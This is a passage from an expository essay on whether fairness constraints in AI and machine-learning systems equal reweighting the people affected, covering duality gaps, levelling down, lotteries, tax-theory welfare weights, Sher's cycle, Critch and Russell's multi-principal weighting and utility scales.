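To study stricter rules, Hu and Chen used support vector machines, which classify people by which side of a boundary they fall on. Their fairness rule caps the covariance between group membership and a person's signed distance from the boundary at ε. They measured a group's welfare as the share of its members who get a favourable decision. As ε shrinks, the boundary often moves without changing anyone's decision, so the classifier fits the data worse and nobody benefits. At certain values of ε, someone's decision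 does change, and if that person loses a favourable decision, one group is worse off and the other gains nothing.

They tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, with men and women as the groups. The rule had no effect once ε exceeded about 0.175. Below that, neither group's welfare rose or fell steadily as the rule tightened, and some classifiers trained under a looser rule Pareto-dominated those trained under a stricter one. Tightening the rule does not necessarily bring the groups' welfare closer together, because it limits a covariance, not a difference in welfare.

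A rule about decisions can harm two groups that are already equally well off. *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare* (Liang and Lu, 2024) describes patients about whom an algorithm knows only their group. Suppose 80% of one group need treatment and 80% of the other do not. Treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second is right for 80% of each. Equalized odds requires that people with the same need have the same chance of treatment in both groups. Because the algorithm knows only each patient's group, it must then treat the same share of both groups. If it treats half, it is right for only 50% of each group. If it treats everyone, it is still right for 80% of the first group but only 20% of the second.

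A parity rule can also drive buyers out of a market. *Parity in Markets* (Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier, 2022) studies buyers with fixed budgets who compete for scarce items, such as advertisers competing for viewers. In one example, two employers must show their job adverts equally to two groups of viewers. Each employer values one group at 1.5 and the other at 0.4. Two other advertisers, exempt from the rule, have values of 5 and 2. Without the rule, each employer buys a third of its preferred group at a price of 1.5. With the rule, an evenly split audience is worth 0.95 to an employer and costs 1, so both employers leave the market. Neither group then sees any job adverts, which satisfies the rule. The exempt advertisers gain from the lack of competition, although in another of the paper's examples every buyer loses.

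Peysakhovich and colleagues find that a floor on the protected viewers' total exposure avoids this kind of waste. If the floor changes the outcome, its multiplier is positive, and the new outcome maximises the market's usual objective plus the multiplier times the exposure. If more exposure for the protected viewers counts as a gain, nobody can then gain without someone else losing. But the floor can hurt the buyers it covers, because it guarantees exposure rather than utility. In one case a covered buyer's utility falls from 1.12 to 1 because other buyers displaced from the subsidised item compete for the item she mainly wanted.

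### The levelling-down objection

In the shared service, the equality rule takes 3 units of utility from A and 1 from B and benefits no one. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the argument from such cases the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, it is in one way better to lower the better-off to the level of the worse-off, even when nobody benefits. Many people find that absurd and conclude that equality is not good in itself.

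Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is common in fair machine learning. Many methods reach parity partly by worsening results for the group with better results, even when this doesn't help the other group. In cancer screening, that would mean missing more cancers in one group to match the rate in another. They think this shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, and they recommend floors, meaning minimum acceptable rates for every group.

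Many egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several, so levelling down is better in one respect but can still be worse overall. Larry Temkin also rejected the objection's assumption that an outcome can be better in some respect only if it is better for someone. For example, many people think it is bad if the wicked fare better than the good, even when making the wicked worse off would help nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider possible justifications of this kind but conclude that developers rarely measure or report what they would need to justify levelling down in practice.

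One proposal would suspend the equality rule when it would level anyone down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equal utilities with a baseline for each group, set by how well the group would do without the rule. This would permit t = 1 in the shared service. But if no group may fall below its baseline, the proposal also blocks equality in the divided hour, where A loses 1.90 and B gains 0.63. It would then prevent all redistribution from the better-off, not only the wasteful kind.

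Someone who replies that equality is one value among several can favour it more selectively. Suppose a planner maximises total utility minus a penalty of c for each unit of gap between A and B. When A is ahead, A's weight is 1 − c. If c is below 1, the planner will never make A worse off unless B gains. If c is between 1 and 2, the planner still chooses full quality for the shared service, but would make it worse for A alone if that were possible. The planner prefers to give both principals nothing only if c is above 2. In the divided hour, a penalty of 0.8 is enough to produce equal utilities, so a planner with c = 0.9 would choose equality there and full quality in the shared service.

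## When do no weights reproduce the constrained choice?

If the set of attainable utilities is not convex, there may be no weights that reproduce the constrained choice. Even when effective weights exist, other choices may tie with the constrained one.

### Ties

With utilities of 3x and y, the effective weights of 0.5 and 1.5 give every division of the full hour the same score, so the equal division only ties with the others. No other weights break the tie in its favor. With weights of 0.51 and 1.49, an hour adds 1.53 to the score if A gets it and 1.49 if B does, so the system gives A the whole hour. With 0.49 and 1.51, it gives B the whole hour. In the square-root example, the frontier is curved, so a small change in the weights changes the division only slightly. Changing them from 0.2 and 1.8 to 0.21 and 1.79 moves A's share from 6 minutes to 6.6.

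In the linear case, a designer who replaced the equality rule with weights would still need a way to choose among the tied divisions. Using a tie-breaker that picks the equal division would bring the equality rule back.

### One choice from three options

Now suppose the system cannot divide anything and must pick one of three options:

| Option | A's utility | B's utility | Total | Score with weights 1 − μ and 1 + μ |
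| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favour A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10μ |
| Favour B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 + 10μ |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

The equal-utility rule selects the compromise, but no value of μ makes the compromise score highest. It scores 8 whatever the value of μ. Favouring B scores more than 10 when μ is positive, favouring A scores more than 10 when μ is negative, and both score 10 when μ is zero. The compromise could score highest only if both principals had negative weights, which would mean the system treated any gain to either of them as a loss.

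For any μ, the highest score in the last column is an upper bound on any total the rule allows, because the penalty for inequality is zero on every equal option. The lowest such bound is 10, at μ = 0, while the best total under the rule is 8. The difference of 2 is the duality gap. When this gap is positive, no weights reproduce the constrained choice.

The compromise is Pareto efficient, since moving to either of the other options would hurt someone. On a convex frontier, that would guarantee that some weights select it. Here the point (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and the system cannot reach the points on that line. If the weights sum to 1, one of the lopsided options scores at least 5 while the compromise scores 4, so no weights select the compromise. Maximin also chooses the compromise and has the same problem, so the equality rule is not the cause.

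The same problem arises with divisible resources if returns increase. Suppose the hour is more useful in long stretches, so that A's utility is 10x² and B's is 10y². Equal utilities require half an hour each, giving each principal 2.5. Equal weights, which the equal marginal utilities at that point suggest, give this division a score of 5, the lowest of any division of the full hour. Giving the whole hour to one principal scores 10.

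In *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963), Hugh Everett acknowledged that multipliers can fail to find a solution, but called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it does find is a true one. With the three options, a positive μ selects favouring B and a negative μ selects favouring A. Each is the best choice under a rule loose enough to permit it, but the method never finds the best choice for a gap of zero. *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, a 1965 letter, objected that this property is of little help, because in simple problems with a non-convex objective, each multiplier immediately gives a solution but there is no apparent way to combine these solutions into a reasonable approximation of the one wanted.

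The same problem arises in deep learning. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, notes that a fixed weighted sum can reach only the points of a trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope. In its example, every penalty coefficient gives a solution that either violates the constraint or satisfies it by more than required, which worsens the objective.

### Lotteries

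The system could reach the missing points by choosing at random. A fair coin toss between favouring A and favouring B gives each principal an expected utility of 5. If the equality rule applies to expected utilities, the toss satisfies it, and the expected total of 10 matches the bound, so there is no duality gap.

Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) explain in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* that, when the number of options is finite, finding the best multipliers amounts to solving a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of the options. The lowest bound therefore equals the best expected total of any permitted lottery, and the duality gap is how much the best total falls when lotteries are ruled out. With m constraints, an optimal lottery needs at most m + 1 options, so under a single rule between A and B it needs at most two.

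The same reasoning gives an exact test for dividing several indivisible items when each principal's utilities for them add up. Positive weights support a division if and only if it would still be efficient if the items could be split. Suppose A values two items at 3 and 2, and B values them at 6 and 3. If A gets the first item and B the second, each has a utility of 3, and no other division of whole items helps one without hurting the other. But if A took the second item and 40% of the first, both would be better off, with 3.2 for A and 3.6 for B, so no positive weights support the original division.

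Allowing lotteries also changes the answer. The compromise was the only equal choice before, but the coin toss never produces it. The coin toss also brings back the tie. With weights of 1 and 1, favouring A, favouring B and every lottery between them each score 10, so the weights don't rank a fair coin above the other options.

Brooks and Geoffrion think that if randomising has a "legitimate and acceptable interpretation", the problem should have allowed it from the start. When the principals are people, whether it has such an interpretation depends on whether a coin toss treats them equally.

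The case for the toss is that it gives A and B the same chance, and each expects 5 instead of 4. If both judge risks by expected utility, both would choose the toss over the compromise beforehand. Imposing the compromise anyway would make both prospects worse for the sake of equality, much as levelling down makes both outcomes worse.

The objection to the coin toss is that it always leaves one principal with 10 and the other with nothing. If the benefit is a medical treatment, the loser goes untreated despite having had an equal chance of getting it. A rule requiring equal utilities forbids this outcome whatever the odds were, while a rule requiring equal expected utilities allows it. A designer who switches from the first rule to the second so that weights will exist has therefore made a moral choice.

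Equal expectations can also require unequal chances. If favouring A gave A 12 instead of 10, a fair coin would give A an expected 6 and B an expected 5. Because A would gain more from winning, the lottery would have to favour A with probability 5/11 and B with probability 6/11 to give each an expected 5.45.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the same decision comes up many times and gains in one round can make up for losses in another. A and B could then take turns without tossing a coin. Over two rounds each would get 10, compared with 8 from two compromises. Over 101 rounds, the best equal plan favours each principal 50 times and compromises once, for a total of 1,008 against a bound of 1,010. The duality gap is still 2, but that is only 0.2% of the total. This fits Everett's observation that multipliers work particularly well for sharing limited resources among many independent activities.

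### Why equality needs stronger conditions than a floor

Suitable weights may not exist even without a duality gap. In a convex problem with a floor, they do exist if some choice leaves everyone strictly above the floor. An equality rule can't be met with room to spare, so the usual substitute is that the system must be able to miss equality slightly in every direction. For A and B, this means it can create a small gap in favour of either one.

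*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) states the condition for machine learning. Each constraint has a value that should be zero, and every combination of sufficiently small values, positive or negative, must be attainable. If all the constraints are inequalities, the condition requires only that some choice satisfy them all strictly.

The shared service fails this condition, and only its linear utilities give it suitable weights. Suppose that quality t instead gives A a utility of √t + t/2 and B a utility of √t − t/2. The total is 2√t and the gap is t, so the rule forces t = 0. The reweighted score is

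2√t − μt,

which for μ of at least 1 is highest at t = 1/μ². A multiplier of 10 leads the system to choose a quality of 0.01, and a multiplier of 100 leads to 0.0001. No multiplier leads to zero. The highest score is 1/μ, which can be made as close to the constrained total of zero as desired, so there is no duality gap, but no finite weights reproduce the choice.

Rewriting an equality as an inequality can create this problem. In the divided hour with square-root utilities, the equal-utility rule has a multiplier of 0.8. The same rule can be written to require that the squared gap between the utilities be at most s, with s set to zero. The shadow price of s is about 4 when s is 0.01 and about 40 when s is 0.0001, and it grows without limit as s approaches zero, even though the division hardly changes. The shadow price grows because a tiny allowance for the squared gap permits a much larger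 gap.

Barthakur and Chamon prove the same effect for the standard problem of finding the smallest vector that solves a set of linear equations. The equations have finite multipliers, but if a single limit on the total squared error replaces them, its multiplier grows without bound as the limit approaches zero. A pair of limits, one on each side of equality, avoids this growth. When both limits are zero, the difference between their multipliers serves as the equality's multiplier.

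### Near-duality in machine learning

Most machine learning problems are non-convex, so a duality gap is possible. Barthakur and Chamon show when it must be small. They begin with an ideal problem in which the system may use any function from a broad class to turn inputs into predictions, not just those of one type of model. The class must let the system use one function for some inputs and another for the rest. No single data point may have positive probability.

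Under these conditions, the attainable combinations of loss and constraint values form a convex set, so the ideal problem has no duality gap. For example, suppose one classifier approves 60% of one group and 40% of another, while a second classifier does the reverse. If the system uses each classifier on a suitably chosen half of the population, it approves 50% of both groups, and its loss is the average of the two classifiers' losses. Choosing between the classifiers at random would give the same result on average, but here a person's features determine which classifier applies.

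A real model has a limited set of parameters. Barthakur and Chamon assume that some setting of the parameters comes within a distance ν of the ideal solution, and they prove that

duality gap ≤ (1 + M)Lν + L·K·R(ν).

M is the sum of the sizes of the ideal problem's multipliers, L limits how fast the losses change with the predictions, and K limits how fast the predictions change with the parameters. R(ν) is the furthest the parameters might have to move for a model that nearly satisfies the constraints to satisfy them exactly. A richer model class makes ν smaller and so reduces both terms. It usually also needs more data, because the bound for a model trained on a sample adds a term for sampling error.

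Earlier bounds for inequality constraints did not need the term with R(ν). If a quantity may be at most 5, a designer can aim for slightly less in the ideal problem, and a close approximation will still comply. If the quantity must be exactly 5, any approximation error may break the constraint, and there is no stricter target to aim for.

The training algorithm is simple. It starts with every multiplier at zero and then repeats three steps:

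1. Train the model on its loss plus each multiplier times the corresponding constraint value.
2. Measure how far each constraint is from zero.
3. Change each multiplier in proportion to that error.

The multiplier on an equality constraint can become negative, unlike the multiplier on a floor. In their experiments, Barthakur and Chamon replaced the full training in the first step with a single small update to the model.

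The algorithm's guarantee covers the average score over many rounds, not whether any particular model satisfies the constraints. In the earlier linear-hour example, the algorithm would keep switching between giving the whole hour to A and giving it to B. A would get the hour in about a quarter of the rounds, so the average would be the equal division. In the example with three options, the algorithm would switch between the option that favours A and the one that favours B. A and B would each average 5, but the algorithm would never choose the compromise.

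Barthakur and Chamon compared exact and approximate parity on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants used to predict who will reoffend within two years. They used 6,172 people and 23 features, with 70% for training and 30% for testing, and repeated the split 10 times. Exact parity required each racial group to have the same share of people predicted to reoffend as the whole population. The approximate versions allowed a group's share to differ from the overall share by up to 0.0001 or 0.01. To make training possible, all versions replaced the yes-or-no predictions in the constraints with a smooth approximation.

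The exact rule produced the smallest difference between the highest and lowest group rates. A tolerance of 0.0001 produced about the same difference, and its multipliers were indistinguishable from those of the exact rule. Even a tolerance of 0.01, or one percentage point, noticeably changed both the multipliers and the difference between groups.

A related test required every group to have a prescribed rate of positive predictions. A rate of 0.5 gave the same test accuracy as ordinary parity. Rates of 0.1 and 0.9 produced classifiers that gave nearly everyone the same prediction, which satisfies parity but is of little use.

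These results show that the algorithm can work well in practice, but they do not test the theorem. This is because the researchers sorted every feature into categories, so some combinations of features have positive probability, and because they used logistic regression, which is not a rich class.

Another approach is to add a squared term to the usual penalty for breaking a constraint, which gives an augmented Lagrangian. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) prove in *AL-COLE* that this closes the duality gap under mild conditions, even in non-convex problems. With the three options, subtracting c times the squared constraint violation gives the lopsided options a score of 10 − 100c, so the compromise wins whenever c is above 0.02.

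Boero and colleagues also used COMPAS, but limited how much predictions could depend on gender and race. Changing a person's recorded gender changed 7.6% of the final model's predictions with ordinary multipliers and 1.5% with the augmented version. Choosing at random among models saved during ordinary training worked about as well, but they consider that impractical because it requires storing and running many models.

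### What the equivalence claim can support

A linear equality rule on utilities is equivalent to a reweighting in convex problems that meet the interior condition, in the sense that the constrained choice is among the best under some fixed weights. This does not extend to every fairness constraint. Even where it holds, the weights alone might not lead a system to make that choice. They also may not be knowable in advance, since they come from solving the constrained problem and may differ in another situation.

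In non-convex learning, with a rich enough model class and enough data, some multipliers give a bound close to the best constrained loss. This result covers only the loss, and two models with similar losses can still treat people very differently. In the example with 101 rounds of taking turns, the best equal plan scores within 0.2% of the bound, but so does a plan that favours A in every round and leaves B with nothing.

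The claim also fails for some rules that have a simple unconstrained equivalent of another type. The squared penalty reproduces the compromise by counting each principal's utility for less the further ahead that principal is, so the weights depend on the outcome and not on who the principal is. A critic who says that every equality rule secretly counts one person's utility for more than another's therefore cannot cite fixed weights in this case.

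## Do the weights stay the same when circumstances change?

For the divided hour, the effective weights depend on how much each principal gets out of the time.

### When A becomes more productive

Write A's utility as a√x and B's as b√y, so that a = 3 and b = 1 in the example so far. A weighted sum is highest where the weighted marginal utilities are equal:

w_A · a/(2√x) = w_B · b/(2√y), so w_B/w_A = (a/b) · √(y/x).

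An equal-utility rule requires a√x = b√y, so √(y/x) = a/b and B's implied weight is a²/b² times A's. An equal-time rule requires x = y, so √(y/x) = 1 and B's implied weight is a/b times A's. With a = 3 and b = 1, these are the earlier ratios of nine to one and three to one.

Suppose A learns to use the service better, so A's factor rises from 3 to 6. One designer has kept the equal-utility rule. Another has replaced it with fixed weights of 1 for A and 9 for B, which gave the same division before the change.

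| System | A's minutes | B's minutes | A's utility | B's utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either system, before the change | 6 | 54 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Equal-utility rule, after | 1.6 | 58.4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights of 1 and 9, after | 18.5 | 41.5 | 3.33 | 0.83 |

Under the rule, A now needs less time to reach any given utility, so A gets less time and both principals end up slightly better off. Under the fixed weights, A gets three times as much time as before, because each minute given to A now produces twice as much utility. B ends up worse off, although nothing about B has changed. To make the utilities equal again, the second designer would have to raise B's weight from 9 to 36.

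The equal-time rule gives the same kind of result. Weights of 1 and 3 used to produce half an hour each, but after the change they give A 48 minutes and B 12. Fixed prices do even worse, because at the old prices of 2.12 per hour for A and 0.71 for B, A would now buy two hours and B half an hour when there is only one hour to sell. The same problem arises in practice in kidney allocation, when a scoring formula fitted to past patients is used to rank new ones.

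Some changes don't affect the weights. If the system had two hours to divide, or if both principals' factors doubled, weights of 1 and 9 would still give equal utilities. This depends on A's and B's returns diminishing in the same way.

On a curved frontier, only one ratio of weights selects a given division, so no single pair of weights matches the equal-utility rule both before and after the change. The statement that the rule counts B's utility nine times as much as A's is true of one situation and does not describe a standing priority for B. If A's factor fell to 1, the implied weights would be equal, and if it fell further, they would favour A. A change of circumstances can therefore help test whether unequal weights show unequal concern.

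The weights can change while the system's values stay the same. Maximin is one fixed objective, and here it chooses the same divisions as the equal-utility rule both before and after the change. Less extreme fixed objectives also imply weights that change. Suppose a system minimises 1/u_A + 1/u_B, which penalises low utilities heavily. With a = 3, it gives A a utility of 1.71 and B a utility of 0.82, the same choice as a weighted sum that counts B about 4.3 times as much as A. With a = 6, the utilities are 2.89 and 0.88, and the implied ratio is about 10.9. B's utility rises when A becomes more productive, which could not happen with fixed weights in this example.

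So a designer can use a fixed objective and still get weights that change with circumstances. It is less clear what happens if the designer sets the changing weights directly, without deriving them from an objective. Economists have studied this question for income taxes.

### Welfare weights without an objective

In tax theory, a person's welfare weight is the value to society of giving that person one more dollar to consume. It reflects both how much the dollar benefits the person and how much that benefit counts. The standard approach derives the weights from an objective. If the objective is total utility, for example, each person's weight is their marginal utility of consumption.

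Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, start from the weights instead, with no overall objective. They judge small reforms that leave tax revenue unchanged. A reform is desirable if the gains, each multiplied by the recipient's weight, add up to more than the weighted losses. For example, taking a dollar from someone with a weight of 0.8 and giving it to someone with a weight of 1.2 would be desirable. A tax system is locally optimal if no such reform is desirable.

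This freedom lets the weights reflect ideas about fairness that are unrelated to anyone's utility. The weights can depend on family background, on how much tax a person already pays, or on what a person would have done under another policy, as with "free loaders", people who would work if there were no benefits.

In that example, people either work and earn 1 or do not work and earn nothing. Each person has a cost of working, and when earnings are taxed at rate τ, a person works only if that cost is at most 1 − τ. Saez and Stantcheva give the usual utilitarian weight to someone with a cost above 1, who would not work even without taxes and benefits. They give a weight of zero to someone with a cost between 1 − τ and 1, who stays at home only because of the tax and the benefits it pays for. A person with a cost of 0.6 therefore has a positive weight when the tax rate is 30%, because she works,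 and a weight of zero when it is 50%.

Once the best tax rate is known, an ordinary sum of utilities with fixed weights can reproduce it, just as fixed weights can reproduce the equal division of the hour. Everyone who is a free loader at that rate gets zero weight. But Saez and Stantcheva point out that nobody could know those weights before solving the problem, and that the weights would typically be wrong once the environment changed.

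Putting the changing weights into the sum does not solve this. A lower tax rate would turn some free loaders into workers, whose utility would start to count, so the sum could rise even if nobody was better off. Saez and Stantcheva warn that such an objective could favour reforms that make everyone slightly worse off. Their method avoids this by holding the weights fixed when evaluating each small reform.

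They accept that the method is local, so if several tax systems each pass the test against small changes, the weights cannot determine which is best.

### Sher's cycle

Itai Sher identifies a more serious problem in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2024). He shows that judgements about small reforms imply judgements about large ones, and that these contradict each other unless the weights have a utilitarian structure.

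His simplest example uses libertarian-motivated weights, which rise with the tax a person pays. The population lives in three regions of equal size, and nobody can move. Anyone can earn an income of z at a personal cost of z²/2, and utility is income minus tax minus this cost. A person who faces no marginal tax chooses an income of 1, at a cost of 0.5. A person who faces a 100% tax on earnings does not work, so she pays no tax.

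Two policies, P and Q, differ in how they tax the East and the Interior:

| | East | Interior | West |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax paid under P | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tax paid under Q | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Utility under either policy | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Under P, people in the East pay a fixed sum of 0.50 and work, while people in the Interior face the 100% rate. Q swaps these arrangements. Both policies raise the same revenue, and everyone is as well off under one as under the other. The government could move gradually from P to Q without anyone gaining or losing at any point, so the weighted sum of gains and losses stays at zero throughout, and P and Q must rank equally.

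A small transfer from each person in the East to each person in the West makes things worse under P, where people in the East pay more tax than people in the West and so have the higher weight. The transfer makes things better under Q, where people in the East pay less. But everyone is also indifferent between P with the transfer and Q with the transfer, so those two must rank equally. The ranking is therefore circular: Q with the transfer is better than Q, which is as good as P, which is better than P with the transfer, which is as good as Q with the transfer.

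Sher proves that this problem extends beyond the example. His theorem assumes that a person's willingness to work does not depend on how rich she is, and that taxes depend only on income. Under these conditions, the weights fit some consistent ranking if and only if they are "structurally utilitarian", meaning that for each type of person, the weight depends only on how well off she is, measured as consumption minus the cost of earning it. Whenever the weights also depend on something else, such as tax paid, there are four policies with equal revenue that form a cycle. These policies can be arbitrarily similar, so restricting the method to small reforms does not prevent cycles.

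The libertarian weights are consistent if incomes are fixed. A higher tax then always makes a person worse off, so a weight that rises with tax paid also rises as the person becomes worse off. The weights can become inconsistent when people can adjust their work, because the same person can then be equally well off with different tax bills.

Local weights based on equal time could produce a similar cycle. Suppose A is equally happy with 10 minutes of fast service or 20 minutes of slow service, while B gets 15 minutes either way. If the system gives more weight to whoever has had less time, a small transfer of utility from A to B is bad when A's service is fast and good when it is slow, even though neither principal cares which service A gets. Maximin avoids this because its weights depend only on how well off A and B are, which is the same in both cases.

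An equal-time rule also avoids the cycle if it stays a constraint, because the system then ranks the permitted choices by total utility alone. But the system may choose something inefficient, as it did under the equal-utility rule for the shared service. Sher's suggestion for tax policy has the same drawback. He would add the moral value to the objective as a separate term, for instance total utility minus a penalty for violating people's entitlement to their income. This ranks policies consistently, but the highest-ranked policy may be one that everyone would prefer to change. Sher thinks this can be an acceptable result of taking rights seriously.

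### Fairness inside a consistent welfare function

The economists Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet had already raised the problem of consistency, though without a proof like Sher's. In *Optimal Income Taxation Theory and Principles of Fairness* (2018), they argue that only a social welfare function can rank policies without cycles while respecting unanimous preferences. They add that many tax reforms are not small, so a method for small changes is not enough.

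They also think economists gave up on welfare functions too quickly, because fairness can enter through the choice of the utility measure instead of the weights. One of their measures is the lump sum that would leave a person as well off as she is now if she could work as much as she liked at some reference wage. Suppose the reference wage is $15 an hour, and a woman who earns $20 an hour is as well off as she would be with $15 an hour and a gift of $5,000. Her score is then 5,000. The measure respects her own preferences between work and income, but doesn't depend on how satisfied she says she is.

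Maximising the lowest such score combines two ideas of fairness. People with the same preferences should end up equally well off even if their earning power differs. People who earn the reference wage should all get the same lump sum, however hard they choose to work, because differences in their incomes then reflect only their preferences.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet conclude that a weighted sum of ordinary utilities could not, in general, do the same job. The right weights depend on everyone in the population and, as in the free-loader example, an economist can find them only after finding the best policy. They are also unreliable for comparing two policies that both fall short of the best, which is what most real reforms involve. For example, in the divided hour, weights of 1 and 36 select equal utilities after A's factor rises to 6. With those weights, giving B the whole hour scores 36, while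 giving each person half an hour scores about 29.7. Maximin scores the same two divisions 0 and 0.71, so it ranks them in the opposite order.

This approach does not cover every idea of fairness. Fleurbaey and Maniquet acknowledge that some principles, such as making consumption proportional to labour, conflict with unanimous preferences whatever the utility measure. Sher has a related doubt about libertarian values. Believing that taxation violates people's rights is different from believing that an extra dollar matters more when it goes to a heavily taxed person, so even a consistent weight on dollars may misrepresent the libertarian view.

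### When the principals hold different beliefs

Weights can also change while a system is running, even if the designer sets them equal at the start and nobody's abilities change. Critch and Russell prove this for an agent whose principals disagree about what is likely to happen.

The analysis assumes that the principals choose the agent's whole policy in advance, including how it will respond to anything it might observe. Each principal judges a policy by the utility they expect from it, given their own beliefs, and Pareto efficiency is defined in terms of these expected utilities. The agent may also choose randomly among policies at the start, which ensures that every efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities for some starting weights.

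The theorem says how an efficient policy must treat those weights as observations come in. After the agent has observed o, principal j's weight is proportional to

w_j · P_j(o),

where w_j is j's starting weight and P_j(o) is the probability that j's initial beliefs gave to those observations, given what the agent has done. The agent then picks the action with the highest weighted sum of expected utilities, using each principal's own beliefs to work out that principal's expectation.

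When the agent makes a single observation o that it cannot influence, j's expected utility beforehand is the sum, over all possible observations, of P_j(o) times the utility that j expects after o. The policy can choose a separate action for each possible observation, so to maximise the weighted sum it must maximise each observation's part of it. In that part, j's utility is multiplied by w_j · P_j(o).

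In one example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Suppose their starting weights are 0.5 each. If the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

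| Division | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 0 | 30 | 15 | 3 |

The robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. In effect, Alice and Bob have made a bet. Each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split, so both prefer this policy in advance.

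No fixed weights can produce the bet. Alice gets the whole cake only if her share of the weight is at least two thirds, and Bob gets it only if her share is at most one third. If her share is between those values, the robot always splits the cake in half. At exactly one third or two thirds, the robot could use the colour to break ties, but Critch and Russell find that one principal is still worse off than under the bet.

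A disagreement changes how the robot divides the cake only if it is large enough. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, a red cake would move the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still cut the cake in half. But small shifts add up when the robot divides a series of cakes. If Alice and Bob keep their original 90% forecasts for each one, Alice's weight is 729 times Bob's after three red cakes. If the fourth cake is green, as Bob predicted, the ratio falls only to 81, and Alice gets that cake too.

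In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, which presents an earlier version of the result, Critch (2017) notes that the formula looks like Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence. But this formula updates how much each principal's interests count, so a principal can lose priority just for having made poor predictions. If the principals share the same beliefs, P_j(o) is the same for all of them and the weights never change.

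For their theorem, Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still do not want to change their own. If Alice were confident only because she had seen the cake, telling Bob would remove the disagreement and the reason to bet. The principals must also stick to the policy afterwards, even though a red cake gives Bob good reason to renegotiate.

Another reason to doubt that the bet is an improvement is that it would deliver a combined utility of only 30, whatever the colour, while an even split would deliver 40. Alice and Bob expect 54 from the bet, and they agree to it only because their beliefs conflict. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity" and argued that it should carry less authority than ordinary agreement.

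As with the coin toss between A and B, a rule that equalises expected utilities allows the bet, which gives each principal an expected utility of 27 by their own beliefs. If the rule instead equalises utilities after the cake has been divided, the robot must cut the cake in half, and Alice and Bob each expect to be 7 units worse off than with the bet.

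## Do the weights depend on how utility is measured?

The weights of 1 for A and 9 for B are based on utilities of 3√x for A and √y for B, both measured in the same unit. If the unit changes for only one of them, the weights change too, even though each gets the same amount of time as before.

### Changing the unit

Suppose a designer measures each principal's utility as a fraction of its maximum, the utility of a full hour. A's utility becomes √x, and B's stays at √y. One new unit of A's utility equals three old ones, so A's weight must triple for the weighted sum to rank the divisions as before.

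| A's minutes | B's minutes | Weights of A and B, old units | Weights of A and B, new units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 54 | 6 | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 30 | 30 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 1 |
| 6 | 54 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 |

Equal time now corresponds to equal weights. The division with the highest unweighted total in the original units, which seemed to count both principals equally, now corresponds to a weight for A three times B's. In general, multiplying a principal's utility by a positive number divides that principal's weight by the same number. This never changes the weight's sign, so the earlier results about zero and negative weights hold in any unit.

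An equal-time rule does not depend on utility, so it gives each principal 30 minutes in either unit, and only the weights it implies change. An equal-utility rule does not determine an allocation until someone chooses the units. It gives B 54 minutes in the old units and each principal 30 in the new ones.

The unit also affects whether the weights stay fixed when circumstances change. When A's factor rose from 3 to 6, the weights for equal time went from 1:3 to 1:6. If the designer rescales again after the change, so that A's new best result counts as 1, A's improvement disappears from the numbers and the weights for equal time are 1:1 both before and after.

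A nonlinear change of scale has a larger effect than multiplying utilities by constants, because it can determine whether suitable weights exist at all. Squaring both original utilities gives 9x for A and y for B, which rank each principal's results in the same order as before. The frontier is now a straight line, and with weights of 1 for A and 9 for B, every division of the full hour ties. Raising the original utilities to the fourth power gives 81x² and y². Both principals then have increasing returns to time, and no positive weights select a division that gives time to both.

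### What choices under risk can settle

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how a person's choices between lotteries can determine the shape of a utility scale. Suppose A is indifferent between half an hour for certain and a 71% chance of the full hour, with nothing otherwise. If nothing counts as 0 and the full hour as 1, half an hour counts as 0.71. Repeating the test with other amounts of time traces out √x. The squared scale would put half an hour at 0.5 and wrongly predict that A prefers the lottery.

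The test cannot fix the unit or the zero point of utility, because √x, 3√x and 5 + 2√x all predict the same choices between lotteries. If B's choices lead to √y, A and B show the same attitude to risk. We can't tell from their choices that A gets three times as much utility from an hour, so that factor of 3 has to come from outside the test.

Harsanyi used this kind of utility in a theorem of 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and so do the planner's. Suppose also that the planner prefers one lottery to another whenever someone prefers it and nobody objects, and is indifferent whenever everyone is. Then for any choice of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions v₁, …, vₙ for the people, the planner's own utility function has the form

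v₀ = w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ + c,

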